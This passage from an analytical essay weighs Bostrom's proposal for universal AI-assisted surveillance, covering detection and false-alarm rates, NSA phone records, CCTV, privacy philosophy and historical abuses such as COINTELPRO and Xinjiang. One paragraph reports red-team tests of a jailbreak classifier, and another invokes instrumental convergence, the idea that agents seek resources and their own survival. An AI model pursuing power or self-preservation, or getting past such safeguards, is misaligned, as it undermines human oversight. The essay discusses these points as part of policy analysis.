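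The formula assumes that failures are independent, which is unlikely when the same software watches everyone. If failures are linked, the chance of stopping every attacker can be higher for the same average success rate. For example, suppose there is a 99 percent chance that the system is perfect and a 1 percent chance that it has a flaw that lets through a tenth of all attackers. On average it stops 99.9 percent of them, yet it has a 99 percent chance of stopping all 8,000, compared with 0.03 percent if failures were independent. But attackers can look for flaws and share them. A trick that worked once could spread within hours, and the designers could not count on the flaw staying rare or unknown.

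### The false alarms

A system that stops nearly every attacker has to flag people on weak evidence, so it will also flag many innocent people. How many depends on the error rate and on how often the software assesses each person. "99.99 percent accurate" could mean that it wrongly flags one person in 10,000 each year, which is 800,000 of the world's eight billion people. It could also mean one in 10,000 each day, which would produce 800,000 false alarms a day, or 292 million a year.

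Almost all the flags would be false even if the software were very good, because attackers are so rare. The base rate, meaning the share of people who are attackers, is one in a million here. Suppose the software flags all 8,000 attackers once during the year. At the yearly error rate, it would also flag 100 innocent people for every attacker. At the daily rate, there would be 36,500 false alarms for every real one. If there were only ten attackers in the world, even the yearly rate would mean 80,000 innocent people flagged for each one.

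The software would raise fewer false alarms if it required stronger evidence before flagging someone, but it would also miss more attackers. Better software improves this trade-off but can't eliminate it as long as some attackers behave like innocent people.

The 100-to-1 ratio happens to match a figure of Bostrom's. He thinks that after the destruction of a few great cities, the public would probably support locking up 100 innocent people for every genuine plotter. The policy would detain anyone judged from unreliable indicators to have more than a 1 percent chance of attempting to destroy a city. With 8,000 plotters, this would mean imprisoning 800,000 innocent people. A milder version he mentions would only bar suspects from the necessary equipment and materials. This might be acceptable if the weapon required a DNA synthesizer, but it would hardly be possible if the weapon required something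 as common as glass.

Most proposals would have a person check each flag before anyone acts on it, which would take relatively little labour. If each check took ten minutes, about 17,000 officers working eight-hour shifts could deal with 800,000 flags a day. Allowing for weekends and holidays, the world would need about 28,000 officers. Even if each check took half an hour, it would need fewer than 100,000, which is small compared with the world's police forces.

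The greater problem is that each officer, reviewing 48 flags a shift, would see a real attacker only about once every three and a half years. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked volunteers to look for particular objects in cluttered images. The volunteers missed the object 7 percent of the time when half the images contained it, and 30 percent of the time when only 1 percent did. If officers missed 30 percent of the real attackers the software flagged, 2,400 out of 8,000 would get through at this step alone.

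A government could guard against this by having several officers check each flag, or by mixing in staged attacks to keep them alert. If their mistakes were independent, four officers who each missed 30 percent of attacks would together miss less than 1 percent. But they would all be watching the same recording, and preparations that looked harmless to one would probably look harmless to the others.

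Bostrom's suggestion of asking 100 randomly chosen citizens runs into the same difficulty. It would take little of anyone's time, since 292 million flags a year would mean about four clips a year for each person in the world. It could also filter out many false alarms. If each citizen had a 5 percent chance of finding a harmless clip suspicious, and they judged independently, about 3 percent of harmless clips would get the ten votes needed to send them to the authorities. That would still be eight million clips a year. More importantly, ordinary citizens could not tell dangerous virology from the harmless kind, and if a clip did show how to make the weapon, 100 strangers would learn how. If 8,000 such clips went out, and one viewer in a million wanted to destroy civilization, we would expect roughly one of the 800,000 showings to reach such a person.

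### What surveillance programmes have achieved

No government has run a panopticon, but some have collected information about nearly everybody in the hope of finding a few terrorists. One of the best-documented examples is the US National Security Agency's (NSA) bulk collection of telephone records, which NSA contractor Edward Snowden revealed in June 2013. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), an independent agency within the executive branch, then investigated the program.

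*Statement of David Medine, Chairman, Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (Medine, 2014), delivered to Congress, describes how the programme worked. Every day, certain telephone companies gave the NSA nearly all their call records, which included the numbers, the time and the duration, but not what people said. An analyst could search the database for a number only after one of 22 designated officials had found reasonable grounds to associate it with terrorism. The search returned the numbers in contact with the suspect's, the numbers in contact with those, and the numbers in contact with that second group. If each number had 100 contacts and none overlapped, a single search would return about a million numbers.

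The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014) recommended that the government end the NSA's programme. The board had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the records made "a concrete difference in the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation" (quoted in the Washington Examiner's *A watchdog agency couldn’t find one instance where NSA phone spying*), and none in which they directly helped to discover a previously unknown terrorist plot (reported at the time by Free Government Information, a website about government documents). Board members had watched the NSA demonstrate the system, received classified briefings from the NSA, the FBI and the CIA, and read classified documents about the programme's effectiveness. They also let the intelligence agencies check the facts in the draft.

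The programme did produce leads. Between May 2006 and May 2009, the NSA sent other agencies 277 reports containing about 2,900 telephone identifiers, according to a government court filing quoted in emptywheel's *Working Thread Section 215 Dragnet Document Dump Part II* (2013), a post on a national-security blog. The filing also states that by the end of 2008, the FBI had opened 27 full investigations based at least partly on such tips. The two periods differ slightly, but fewer than one identifier in a hundred seems to have led to a full investigation.

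The Obama administration publicly claimed that the programme had been useful in 12 cases. According to the blog emptywheel, in seven of these the records provided only non-critical information that investigators could have obtained in other ways, and in four they provided nothing of value. The blog treats those four as padding, which is a little unfair, because learning that a suspect has no apparent contacts in the country can let investigators concentrate on someone else. But this is a modest benefit for a programme that collected most of a nation's call records, and it is very different from catching an attacker whom nobody suspected.

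The best-known success is the case of Basaaly Moalin, whom the government identified through the programme and later convicted, according to the privacy group EPIC. He had sent money to the Somali militant group al-Shabaab and was not planning an attack in the United States. Two of the board's five members, Rachel Brand and Elisebeth Collins Cook, disagreed with parts of its analysis and two of its twelve recommendations.

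In *Do NSA's Bulk Surveillance Programs Stop Terrorists?*, Bergen, Sterman, Schneider and colleagues (2014) at the think tank New America examined what prompted the investigations of 225 people whom the United States had charged with terrorism since the September 2001 attacks. Bulk telephone records played an identifiable part in at most 1.8 percent of the cases, or about four. Targeted NSA surveillance of foreigners abroad accounted for another 4.4 percent. Most investigations began with informants, tips from families and communities, or other traditional methods. The public record did not show how more than a quarter of the investigations began, so the NSA's true share could be higher.

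Congress banned bulk collection in 2015 and replaced it with a narrower programme, which the NSA has since shut down. According to a 2020 PCLOB report, the agency weighed the programme's intelligence value against its costs and its problems with compliance and faulty data. Terrorists had increasingly moved to chat applications and encrypted messages, and PCLOB concluded that a programme limited to traditional telephone calls was unlikely to have provided much value. This gives some support to universal surveillance, since a system that records everything leaves fewer channels to move to. But the NSA had chosen to monitor telephone calls with terrorists in mind, and within two decades they were mostly communicating in other ways.

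Street cameras come closer to a panopticon in that they record what people do and someone may be watching live. *CCTV Surveillance for Crime Prevention* (Piza et al., 2019) combined 76 evaluations from four decades that compared places that installed cameras with similar places that did not. Crime fell by about 13 percent relative to the comparison areas. The effect was largest in car parks, and schemes in which staff actively watched the screens did better than those that only recorded. Cameras had no significant effect on violent crime. This suggests that they work partly by making people afraid of getting caught, which does not deter the apocalyptic residual.

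These studies give us reason to doubt large promises about surveillance, but none of them tests the panopticon Bostrom describes, which would record what people say and what they do with their hands, and try to recognise suspicious acts by anyone. The phone programme used records of who called whom to search for the contacts of people already under suspicion. Street cameras cover small areas, so a burglar can go elsewhere. There were also few major terrorist plots in the United States to discover, so even a good system might have found little. A government watching for one known weapon would have a clearer target than one watching for terrorism of every kind.

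### How accurate is AI monitoring?

The phone programme relied heavily on human analysts, whereas in a panopticon AI would make the first judgement. Today's AI systems can process far more video, sound and text than people could, but their accuracy varies greatly with what they have to recognise.

Surveillance systems do best when they look for something specific. London's Metropolitan Police use live facial recognition to compare passers-by with a list of wanted people. In the year to September 2025, the cameras scanned more than three million faces and produced ten false alerts, or about one per 300,000 scans, according to the force's own report. If a worldwide system scanned everyone once a day with the same error rate, it would produce about 27,000 false alerts a day, which human reviewers could easily handle. But the software only has to decide whether two pictures show the same person.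 The police choose whom to look for, and someone who has never come to their attention would not be on the list. The error rate also leaves out wanted people whom the cameras failed to recognise.

Recognising a dangerous object is harder. In October 2025, an AI system that searches for guns in school camera footage mistook a student's crisp packet for a weapon at a high school in Baltimore County, Maryland. The school district's security staff checked the alert and cancelled it, but the principal, who had not seen the cancellation, reported the alert to the school's police officer. Armed police then handcuffed the student. The error rate can't be estimated from one case, but the case shows that police can act on a false alarm even after human reviewers have correctly cancelled it.

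Sound can be just as ambiguous. New York City's ShotSpotter system uses microphones, software and human reviewers to locate gunfire. In 2024 the city's comptroller examined several months of alerts and found that police had confirmed a shooting in only 8 to 20 percent of cases, depending on the month. Some of the other alerts may have come from real shots that left no evidence, so the share of false alarms is uncertain. Even so, officers often found nothing they could act on, and a gunshot is much more distinctive than somebody preparing a weapon.

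The most relevant results come from screening text. AI companies already use software to screen conversations for attempts to get help with chemical and biological weapons. Sharma, Tong, Mu and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, tested one such filter at Anthropic with 10,000 prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving dangerous answers. The filter cut the share of prompts that succeeded from 86 percent to 4.4 percent. It also made the chatbot refuse an additional 0.38 percent of ordinary requests. In January 2026, *Constitutional Classifiers++* reported a newer version that refused only 0.05 percent of ordinary traffic and needed far less computing power.

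This is a large improvement in one year, and it concerns the kind of attack a panopticon might be built to stop. But an error rate of 0.05 percent, or one in 2,000, would produce four million false alarms a day if it applied to one daily judgement about each person in the world. And a filter that misses 4.4 percent of deliberate attempts would miss about 350 out of 8,000. The comparison is rough, because the prompts came from a test and a panopticon would have many chances to notice the same attacker. Someone who fooled the text filter might still be noticed when he ordered supplies or started work in a laboratory.

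Surveillance could catch far more attackers if it had several chances to notice each one. If a system had five independent chances and missed the attacker 10 percent of the time on each, only one attacker in 100,000 would escape all five. Each check could also flag innocent people, so more checks would produce more false alarms. Requiring several suspicious signs before raising an alarm would reduce the false alarms, but would miss attackers who showed only one.

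Developers could build better systems than these in late 2026, and AI has been improving quickly. Future software could analyse a person's movements, purchases and conversations together, and do so far more accurately than these gun detectors analyse images. But tests on ordinary crimes could never show that it would miss fewer than one in 11,500 attackers who were using a new weapon and trying to avoid detection. Governments would have to run a very large number of realistic mock attacks, and even these would include only the tricks the testers had thought of.

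### Would the authorities use it to stop the attack?

The calculations so far assume that a government will try to prevent any attack it detects. Tabarrok accuses Bostrom of confusing a state that *can* reduce the risk with a state that *will*. Existing governments could solve many problems that they leave alone or make worse. Few have national carbon taxes, and nearly all subsidize farming at the expense of their own citizens and the environment, because a small group gains a lot while everyone else loses a little. He expects a world government to behave worse, since it could spread the costs of favouring a small group over billions of people who would hardly notice. He adds that rulers with a panopticon would not need to stop a pandemic to stay rich and powerful.

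One of Tabarrok's readers replied that the passage Tabarrok quotes against Bostrom does not say that power is sure to be used well. When Bostrom writes that "effective global governance" would make a solution trivial, "effective" might already imply that the government has the right aims. This is a fair reading, but it does not answer Tabarrok's practical question of how anyone would get such a government.

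A better reply is that farmers profit from farm subsidies, but no large group profits from letting a lone attacker set off a nuclear bomb, which would endanger the rulers, their families and their tax revenue. Governments that disagree about almost everything else already try to stop terrorists on their own territory. Whatever else a ruler wanted from universal surveillance, he would normally also want it to prevent attacks that could kill him or bring down his state.

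The reply is weaker for weapons that don't threaten everyone. A ruling group that had vaccinated itself might do little to stop a plague among people it despised. Ordinary incentives could also make the system less effective. Bostrom thinks it could pay for itself by reducing crime, but its staff would then see a huge number of thefts and assaults for every attempt at mass destruction. Politicians who had to show results every year might assign the best reviewers to the common crimes. If twenty years passed without an attack, officials could not easily tell whether the system was working or nobody had tried, so they might cut its budget either way.

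Willingness and ability are therefore separate requirements. The officials who ran the phone programme seem to have been willing, since Medine reported that the board saw no evidence of bad faith on their part, but the programme still achieved very little. The panopticon Tabarrok fears would have plenty of ability. If there were an 80 percent chance that a government would keep the system aimed at preventing mass destruction, and a 92 percent chance that a system used that way would stop every attack, the chance of complete protection would be about 74 percent.

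## What would it cost if it were never abused?

Suppose honest people ran the panopticon, enforcing the law as it stands, never using a recording for their own advantage, and leaving political opponents alone. Everyone would still have to pay for the system and live under it. Many people would also benefit, because cameras that can catch someone building a weapon can also catch burglars.

### The money

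Bostrom thinks the world could afford his High-tech Panopticon at US$140 per person a year, but he doesn't estimate what it would actually cost. For eight billion people, that price comes to about $1.1 trillion a year, a little under 1 percent of world GDP and less than half of what governments spend on their armed forces.

A rough budget suggests that $140 is optimistic but not absurd. The figures below are illustrative assumptions for a tag that films 16 hours a day. AI companies charge by the token, a small unit of text or image data. In 2025, the cheapest models that accept images cost about ten cents per million tokens.

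| Item | Assumption | Yearly cost per person |
|---|---|---|
| Tag | $60 device, replaced every two years | $30 |
| Storage | Video at 1 megabit per second, deleted after 30 days; disks at $20 per terabyte | under $5 |
| AI analysis | One image every ten seconds, at 250 tokens per image and ten cents per million tokens | $53 |
| Police | One extra officer per 1,000 people, at $20,000 a year | $20 |

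These items add up to about $108, which leaves $32 for data transmission, indoor sensors, reviewers and supervision. The total depends heavily on how often the software analyzes an image. One image every ten seconds would give it 30 chances to detect someone who needs five minutes to assemble a bomb. At one image per second, the analysis alone would cost about $530 per person, and the whole system almost 4 percent of world GDP. More capable models also cost more than the cheapest ones, though AI prices have been falling quickly.

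Transmission could be a bigger obstacle than computing. Each tag would upload about 216 gigabytes a month, roughly ten times what an average smartphone uses. Hundreds of millions of people also have no electricity at home. The tags could analyse the video themselves and send only suspicious clips, but then nobody could go back and search the rest of the footage. In the poorest countries, $140 is more than a tenth of an average income, so richer countries would have to pay.

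Bostrom's hope that the system would pay for itself depends largely on savings from police, courts and prisons. Rich countries typically spend between 1 and 2 percent of GDP on these. A system that cost 1 percent would have to eliminate at least half of that spending to break even on public budgets alone. Counting what crime costs its victims makes it easier to break even, but crime would still have to fall very sharply.

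### What people would gain

Bostrom offers no data for the ordinary benefits he mentions: less crime, milder punishment and more trust between strangers.

The evidence is best for crime. Street cameras reduced it only modestly, but a large expansion of Denmark's DNA database better shows what happens when detection becomes much more likely. The economists Anne Sofie Tegner Anker, Jennifer Doleac and Rasmus Landersø found that adding offenders to the database reduced reoffending within the following year by up to 42 percent. Those offenders knew that the police could now identify them from a hair or a drop of blood. A panopticon would make everyone similarly easy to identify for nearly every crime.

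Around 450,000 homicides occur worldwide each year. If mass surveillance that was never abused prevented half of them, it would save about 225,000 lives a year. It would also prevent a great deal of domestic violence and child abuse that now happens out of sight, and its recordings could clear innocent suspects. These benefits are large, and opponents of surveillance should take them into account.

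A state that caught more criminals could, in principle, punish each one less. If a burglar has a 10 percent chance of going to prison for two years, the average punishment per burglary is 2.4 months. A state that caught every burglar could impose the same average punishment by imprisoning each one for 2.4 months. Criminologists generally find that the likelihood of punishment deters people more than its severity, so the shorter sentences might deter burglary better. But legislators would have to shorten the sentences. If they kept the two-year sentence, the number of burglars in prison would grow unless burglary fell by at least 90 percent.

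The claim about trust is the weakest. Bostrom reasons that strangers could deal with each other more freely if they knew cheats would face consequences. That is plausible for business, where people already buy from strangers online because the website will refund them. But relying on enforcement isn't the same as trusting someone. If everyone behaves well because a camera is on, nobody learns who would have behaved well without one, and friends have fewer chances to show that they can keep a secret.

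The idea that even a hint of observation makes people more honest has not held up well. In 2006 the psychologists Melissa Bateson, Daniel Nettle and Gilbert Roberts reported that colleagues paid nearly three times as much into a coffee-room honesty box when a picture of eyes, rather than flowers, hung above it. But in 2017 Stefanie Northover and colleagues combined many later experiments and found that such pictures do not make people more generous. Unlike a picture, real surveillance can lead to penalties, so this result doesn't show that cameras have no effect. It suggests that any improvement in behavior would come from fear of penalties rather than better character.

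All these gains require the authorities to use the system against ordinary crime. Officers who looked only for weapons of mass destruction would catch no burglars and save nothing on prisons. But if they enforced every law, they would enforce the bad ones too. Sex between men was a crime in England until 1967, and a panopticon in 1950 would have caught almost every gay man in the country without any abuse of power. Reformers might have found it harder to change the law if nobody had been able to break it in private. If supporters of surveillance count the benefits of enforcing every law, they must also count these harms, which a system limited to weapons of mass destruction would avoid.

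### How surveillance changes behaviour

Innocent people may avoid lawful activities because they fear how these would look, which lawyers call a chilling effect. Snowden's revelations in June 2013 gave researchers an unusual chance to measure it, because millions of people suddenly learned that the American government could read much of what they did online.

Pew Research Center (2015) found that 22 percent of US adults said they had changed how they used various technologies "a great deal" or "somewhat" since the revelations. Among those who had heard of the surveillance programmes, 18 percent said this about email and 17 percent about search engines. In a November 2013 survey by the writers' organisation PEN, 28 percent of the members who replied said they had censored themselves. These figures may be too high, since people can misremember what they did or want to appear principled.

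In *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (2015), Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker collected weekly Google data on 282 search terms in the United States and ten other countries throughout 2013. Some terms came from a list the US Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media, some were merely embarrassing, and others were among the year's most popular searches. Nearly 6,000 online workers each rated one term, judging for example how likely it was to get someone into trouble with the government. Searches for terms rated high on this question fell by roughly 10 percent after the revelations.

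This is a moderate effect, and its size is uncertain. A later summary of the research puts it at 5 percent. Google publishes only relative search volumes, so nobody can tell how many searches people avoided. An earlier version of the study prompted claims that Americans had stopped searching for forbidden words. StatsChat's *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014), a post on a statistics blog, called this "a wild exaggeration" of a small but definite change. The earlier version found the change only in the United States, while the 2015 version found it across countries.

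Between January 2012 and August 2014, people viewed 48 English Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related topics, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack", more than 81 million times. Average monthly views fell by 19 percent after the revelations. A statistical model that accounts for the earlier upward trend gives an immediate drop of over 30 percent. The drop is just under 25 percent without the article on Hamas, whose readership had soared during two wars in Gaza.

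Fear doesn't explain all of this drop, because traffic to English Wikipedia as a whole fell by about 15 percent at the same time. Articles about American security agencies are a better comparison, since they probably attract similar readers but are less likely to worry them. In one analysis, the 30 most sensitive terrorism articles lost 26 percent of their views and the security articles lost 19 percent. In another, which corrects for the similarity between neighbouring months, the losses were 25 and 7 percent. The terrorism articles therefore lost an extra 7 or 18 percentage points, depending on the method. Part of that extra drop may have been interest returning to normal after the Boston Marathon bombing, which took place seven weeks before the revelations.

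How long the effect lasted is also uncertain. Views resumed their slow rise after the drop if the analysis includes the article on Hamas, but kept falling by about 26,000 a month if it doesn't. There is a good reason to leave that article out, but a conclusion about permanent fear should not depend so much on a single article.

*Privacy Behaviors After Snowden* reports a much weaker reaction. It tracked American web users from May 2013 to January 2014 and found that their interest in privacy rose briefly, then returned to its earlier level or fell below it, even though the press kept covering the story. The share of people searching for "privacy" on Bing rose by at most 0.003 percentage points in the first week. Six weeks later, the share searching for "royal baby" rose by 1.5 points on the day Prince George was born. Use of Tor, software that hides what people do online, grew by no more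 than 10 percent.

These results are consistent with the others because they concern a different kind of behaviour. Someone can decide not to look up dirty bombs without reading a privacy policy or installing special software. Together the studies suggest that most people did little to protect themselves, while a minority avoided some sensitive subjects, at least for a while. That avoidance does harm even if no official ever misuses the data, because people who are afraid to read about terrorism will find it harder to judge whether their government is dealing with it sensibly.

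A panopticon could have a much larger effect, since it would record conversations and private life as well as searches, and nobody could forget the camera around their neck. Or people might get used to it, as they got used to carrying phones that record their location. We can't tell which would happen from research on a news story about hidden surveillance.

### What the Stasi left behind

Evidence about longer and more intense surveillance comes from East Germany. In the 1980s, about 1 percent of its people secretly informed for the Ministry for State Security (the Stasi). Most informers kept their ordinary jobs and reported on friends, neighbours and colleagues.

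*The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2019) tests whether the damage outlasted the regime. The central government made almost all policy, but the Stasi's district offices recruited informers in their own ways. Neighbouring counties on opposite sides of a district border therefore had the same laws but different numbers of informers. The paper compares such counties using surveys taken after Germany reunified in 1990. A county might have had more informers because its people were already unusual, so the paper uses the density of informers in the rest of the county's district to isolate differences that came from the district office.

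An increase of one standard deviation in informer density, which is a typical difference between counties and more than a third of the average density, lowered trust in strangers by a tenth of a standard deviation. It also reduced income by 84 euros a month and raised the share of time people spent unemployed by 1.4 percentage points. Self-employment and interest in politics also fell. Differences in education seem to explain much of the economic damage. In the peer-reviewed version, Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2021) again found that people in heavily monitored areas had persistently lower trust in each other and in institutions.

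This careful study of Stasi spying doesn't cover a system that is never abused. It compares more spying with less inside a dictatorship, and the Stasi used what it learned to ruin careers and relationships. Much of the harm may come from discovering that a friend was an informer, and a camera that everyone can see involves no such betrayal. But in Bostrom's design, each person's tag also records everyone nearby, so the system would record anything people confided to a friend.

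The Stasi effect, a loss of 84 euros a month, comes to about 1,000 euros a year. If an honest panopticon reduced incomes in a rich country by only a fifth as much, the loss per person would exceed Bostrom's $140. The social effects of surveillance could easily cost more than the cameras, or, if Bostrom is right about trust, they could bring benefits worth more than the cameras cost. We can't tell which from existing studies, because no society has tried honest surveillance of everyone.

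### Is privacy a right?

The legal scholar Neil Richards thinks surveillance does harm even when nobody punishes anyone. He argues that people need "intellectual privacy", the freedom to read, think and talk to confidants without an audience, because new and unpopular ideas usually begin in a form their authors would be embarrassed to defend in public. He says surveillance "inclines us to the mainstream and the boring". Keeping it secret would not help for long, since secret programmes leak, as the NSA's did.

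An honest system that deleted everything irrelevant might do little harm to the thinking of people who believed its promise, since they probably fear mostly the consequences of being watched. But nobody wearing a tag could check what the system had deleted, so even an honest government would have to persuade billions of people of its honesty, including many whose own governments have lied to them.

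Philosophers in the republican tradition, which goes back to ancient Rome, make an objection that doesn't depend on how anyone feels. In the version Philip Pettit developed in *Republicanism* (1997), freedom means that nobody has the power to interfere in your life at will. A slave whose master is kind and never gives an order is still a slave, because the master could change his mind. In the same way, a panopticon whose operators had unchecked power would make everyone less free as soon as it was switched on, even if the operators never abused it.

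This is a real loss, but in Pettit's theory only unchecked power makes people unfree, so the objection is much weaker if citizens can control the operators through courts and elections. The theory also applies to power held by private individuals. If any neighbour could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery, you would live at the mercy of every neighbour, and so you would not be free in Pettit's sense either.

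In *Unfit for the Future* (2012), by contrast, the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu deny that a strong moral right to privacy stands in the way of more surveillance. They argue that it is generally easier to do harm than good, and that technology keeps widening the gap by enabling small groups to kill very large numbers of people. They think liberal societies may need more surveillance to protect themselves against such attacks.

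Many people find it obvious that there is a right to privacy, but it is hard to say what it is a right to. If it were a right that others not know certain facts about you, a neighbour who accidentally overheard your quarrel through an open window would have violated it. Judith Jarvis Thomson suggested in 1975 that the right to privacy is really a collection of other rights, such as rights over our bodies and our property. If someone breaks into your house to read your diary, we can explain the wrong as a violation of your property rights in the house and the diary.

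If that is correct, forcing people to wear a camera still interferes with their bodies, and installing sensors in their bedrooms interferes with their homes. And even if nobody had a right to privacy, people would still have an interest in it, just as they have an interest in quiet streets. Persson and Savulescu's argument therefore makes surveillance easier to justify when the danger is great enough, but doesn't make it harmless.

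### Comparing the cost with devastation

A disaster that just reached Bostrom's threshold for devastation would kill 1.2 billion people. If each victim would otherwise have lived another 40 years, the disaster would take 48 billion years of life. Suppose that living under a panopticon, even one that is never abused, makes every year 5 percent less valuable to everyone. Someone who accepted this figure would be indifferent between 20 years with the tag and 19 without it. Across eight billion people, the annual loss would equal 400 million years of life. Preventing half of all homicides would offset only about 9 million of that.

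On these assumptions, surveillance that was never abused would take 120 years to do as much harm as one devastation, or 600 years if the burden were 1 percent instead of 5. Few people who regard privacy as a right would say that it must never give way, even to save a billion lives, though they may object to measuring its loss at all.

If a civilization-destroying technology were certainly coming, the ordinary burdens of surveillance could hardly settle the question alone. Suppose that without the panopticon there would be a 5 percent chance of devastation every year. The panopticon would be worth its burdens if it removed a sixth of that danger beyond what the best alternative could remove. A system that missed too many attackers might not reduce the danger that much, but if it did, opponents would need to show that it caused some larger harm.

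The larger harm Tabarrok describes is a tyranny that nobody can remove. If such a regime halved the value of everyone's life, it would do as much harm as one devastation every 12 years it lasted.

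## Would the power be abused, and could the abuse become permanent?

Tabarrok does not treat permanent tyranny as an unlucky accident that might befall a panopticon. He thinks the incentives of its rulers would push them towards it. His argument has four steps:

1. States serve the people who hold power in them, and serve everybody else only when something forces them to.
2. What forces them is that their subjects can organise, resist, leave or support a rival. A worldwide panopticon would take most of these options away.
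3. Keeping power helps rulers whatever else they want, so they have a reason to use the panopticon for that purpose.
4. They would therefore turn it on their opponents, and nobody could stop them.

The claim about keeping power comes from AI safety research, where "instrumental convergence" is the idea that agents with very different goals will want some of the same things, such as resources and their own survival. The argument therefore applies to well-meaning rulers too. A world government that sincerely wanted to prevent mass destruction would know it could no longer do so if it lost power, so it could come to see its political opponents as a danger to humanity. Tabarrok expects such a government to kill or imprison dissenters, blame minorities for its failures, and block even harmless inventions if they might enrich a rival class.

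States generally serve those who hold power, but in a democracy that includes many people. In *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues argue that leaders look after whichever group they need to stay in office. A dictator who depends on a few dozen generals can buy them off individually, but a prime minister who depends on ten million voters can't, so she does better by providing things that benefit nearly everyone, such as roads and public order. On this theory, even a selfish elected government with mass surveillance would keep serving most citizens as long as it still needed their votes.

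A panopticon would make it easier for a government to escape the checks on its power. It would record how everyone voted unless its designers exempted polling booths, which would be fairly safe because nobody can build a weapon in one. Exempting a journalist's meetings with sources or a lawyer's meetings with clients would be harder, because attackers could use the same exemption to hide. Judges could still rule against the government and legislators could still vote against it, but whoever controlled the recordings could blackmail them with evidence of affairs or debts.

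Tabarrok's argument is weakest where it infers that people with a reason to abuse power will abuse it. Every democracy with an army gives its officers the means to overthrow it, and in rich democracies they almost never try. Habit, law and professional pride evidently restrain people who could profit from breaking the rules. However, a general who plans a coup also needs thousands of soldiers to obey him, and he can't be sure they will. A panopticon that needed only a small staff would lack that safeguard. It would also have to stay in trustworthy hands through many changes of government. If each new government had a 95 percent chance of being trustworthy, the chance that ten in a row would be is only about 60 percent.

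Tabarrok also points out that states have come closer than anyone else to killing on Bostrom's scale. The Khmer Rouge caused the deaths of about a fifth of Cambodia's people, and tens of millions died under Stalin and Mao. These cases show what unchecked rulers can do, but surveillance was not the main cause of most of the deaths. Mao's famine was so deadly partly because local officials reported harvests that didn't exist. A ruler who could monitor every granary might have acted sooner, if he had wanted to.

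One reader objected that a state with very powerful AI would have no reason to kill dissenters, since they couldn't threaten it. That might make the tyranny less bloody, but no easier to remove. Tabarrok replied that Bostrom's proposal doesn't assume such an AI. The premises therefore make abuse a serious danger, particularly over a long period, but not a certainty.

### How governments have misused surveillance

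Function creep, the use of a system for purposes beyond the one that justified it, can happen without anybody intending it. In March 2020 Singapore launched TraceTogether, a phone app that recorded which other users had been nearby, so that health officials could trace the contacts of people with COVID-19. In June the minister responsible, Vivian Balakrishnan, promised that the government would use the data only for contact tracing. In January 2021, when nearly four in five residents had joined, another minister told Parliament that the police could also demand the data for criminal investigations. The police had already done so in a murder case. Balakrishnan admitted that he had not thought of the Criminal Procedure Code, the general law that gave the police this power.

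Nobody had to decide to expand the system. The police already had a legal right to almost any data, and the promise failed because no one had written an exception to that right. Few people would object to the police solving a murder, and the government later corrected itself. Parliament limited police access to investigations of seven categories of serious crime, and in 2023 the government closed the programme and deleted nearly all the data.

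The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) went much further in the United States. Between 1956 and 1971 it ran secret programmes called COINTELPRO, which a Senate committee under Frank Church investigated in 1975 and 1976. The Bureau began by disrupting the Communist Party, which it regarded as an arm of a hostile foreign power. It then extended the methods to the Socialist Workers Party, the Ku Klux Klan, Black nationalist groups and student opponents of the Vietnam War. The Church Committee counted 2,370 approved actions, including breaking up marriages, getting people fired and setting violent groups against each other.

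The purpose of the FBI's surveillance of Martin Luther King changed over time. The FBI began tapping his telephones because it suspected one of his advisers of being a communist. It also placed microphones in his hotel rooms, and then, in 1964, sent him recordings with an anonymous letter that he understood as an invitation to kill himself. The Bureau also investigated the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People for more than 25 years, although an early report had found that the organisation tended to avoid communists. The Church Committee concluded that the FBI had taken on the job of protecting the existing social and political order, which is close to what Tabarrok predicts.

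The programmes ended because of a burglary. In March 1971 eight activists broke into a small FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, and mailed the files they stole to newspapers. About 200 agents looked for the burglars, but the FBI never charged any of them. Defenders of democratic institutions can fairly say that the press and Congress then did their jobs. But in a panopticon the FBI would have been doing the monitoring, and it would probably have caught the burglars while they were still planning the break-in.

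Xinjiang, in north-western China, comes closest to preventive policing of a whole population. After riots and several deadly attacks, the Chinese government began a campaign against terrorism there in 2014, aimed mainly at the Uyghurs and other Muslim peoples. The police use the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which combines data from checkpoints, cameras, phones and home visits, and flags people for investigation.

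Human Rights Watch obtained the app that officers use and analysed its code with a German security company. *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) reports that the app directed officers' attention to 36 types of people. The app treated lawful behaviour as suspicious, including using an unusual amount of electricity, avoiding the front door, collecting money for a mosque "with enthusiasm", and having any of 51 internet tools, such as WhatsApp.

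According to leaked documents that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019, the system flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang in one week of June 2017. The authorities sent 15,683 of them to "education and training" camps and arrested another 706 as criminal suspects. The Chinese government has called the documents fabricated. If they are genuine, the authorities detained about 22 people without criminal proceedings for each one they arrested as a suspect. Many governments would be tempted to do the same if they feared an attack that could destroy a city.

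Governments built each of these systems in response to a real danger. People outside the government could discover the misuse and object to it quite easily in Singapore, only by luck in the United States, and hardly at all in Xinjiang. We can't infer from three notorious cases how often governments abuse surveillance, because systems that cause no scandal attract little study. But these cases are evidence that neither a democratic constitution nor a worthy purpose is enough protection.

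### Does digital surveillance help autocrats stay in power?

The most careful evidence comes from *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), which studied how local unrest and police purchases of facial-recognition software affect each other in China. It used 9,267 episodes of protest, public demands and political threats that news media reported between 2014 and 2020. From nearly three million government contracts, it also identified 28,023 in which the police or other security agencies bought from companies that make such software.

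When a prefecture, an administrative area below the province, had one standard deviation more unrest than usual, its security agencies bought about 0.2 standard deviations more facial-recognition AI in the next quarter. Something else, such as rapid economic growth, might have caused both the unrest and the purchases. The economists therefore repeated the analysis using only the differences in unrest that they could predict from local weather, since a thunderstorm can keep a crowd from gathering. The estimated effect rose to between 0.35 and 0.38 standard deviations.

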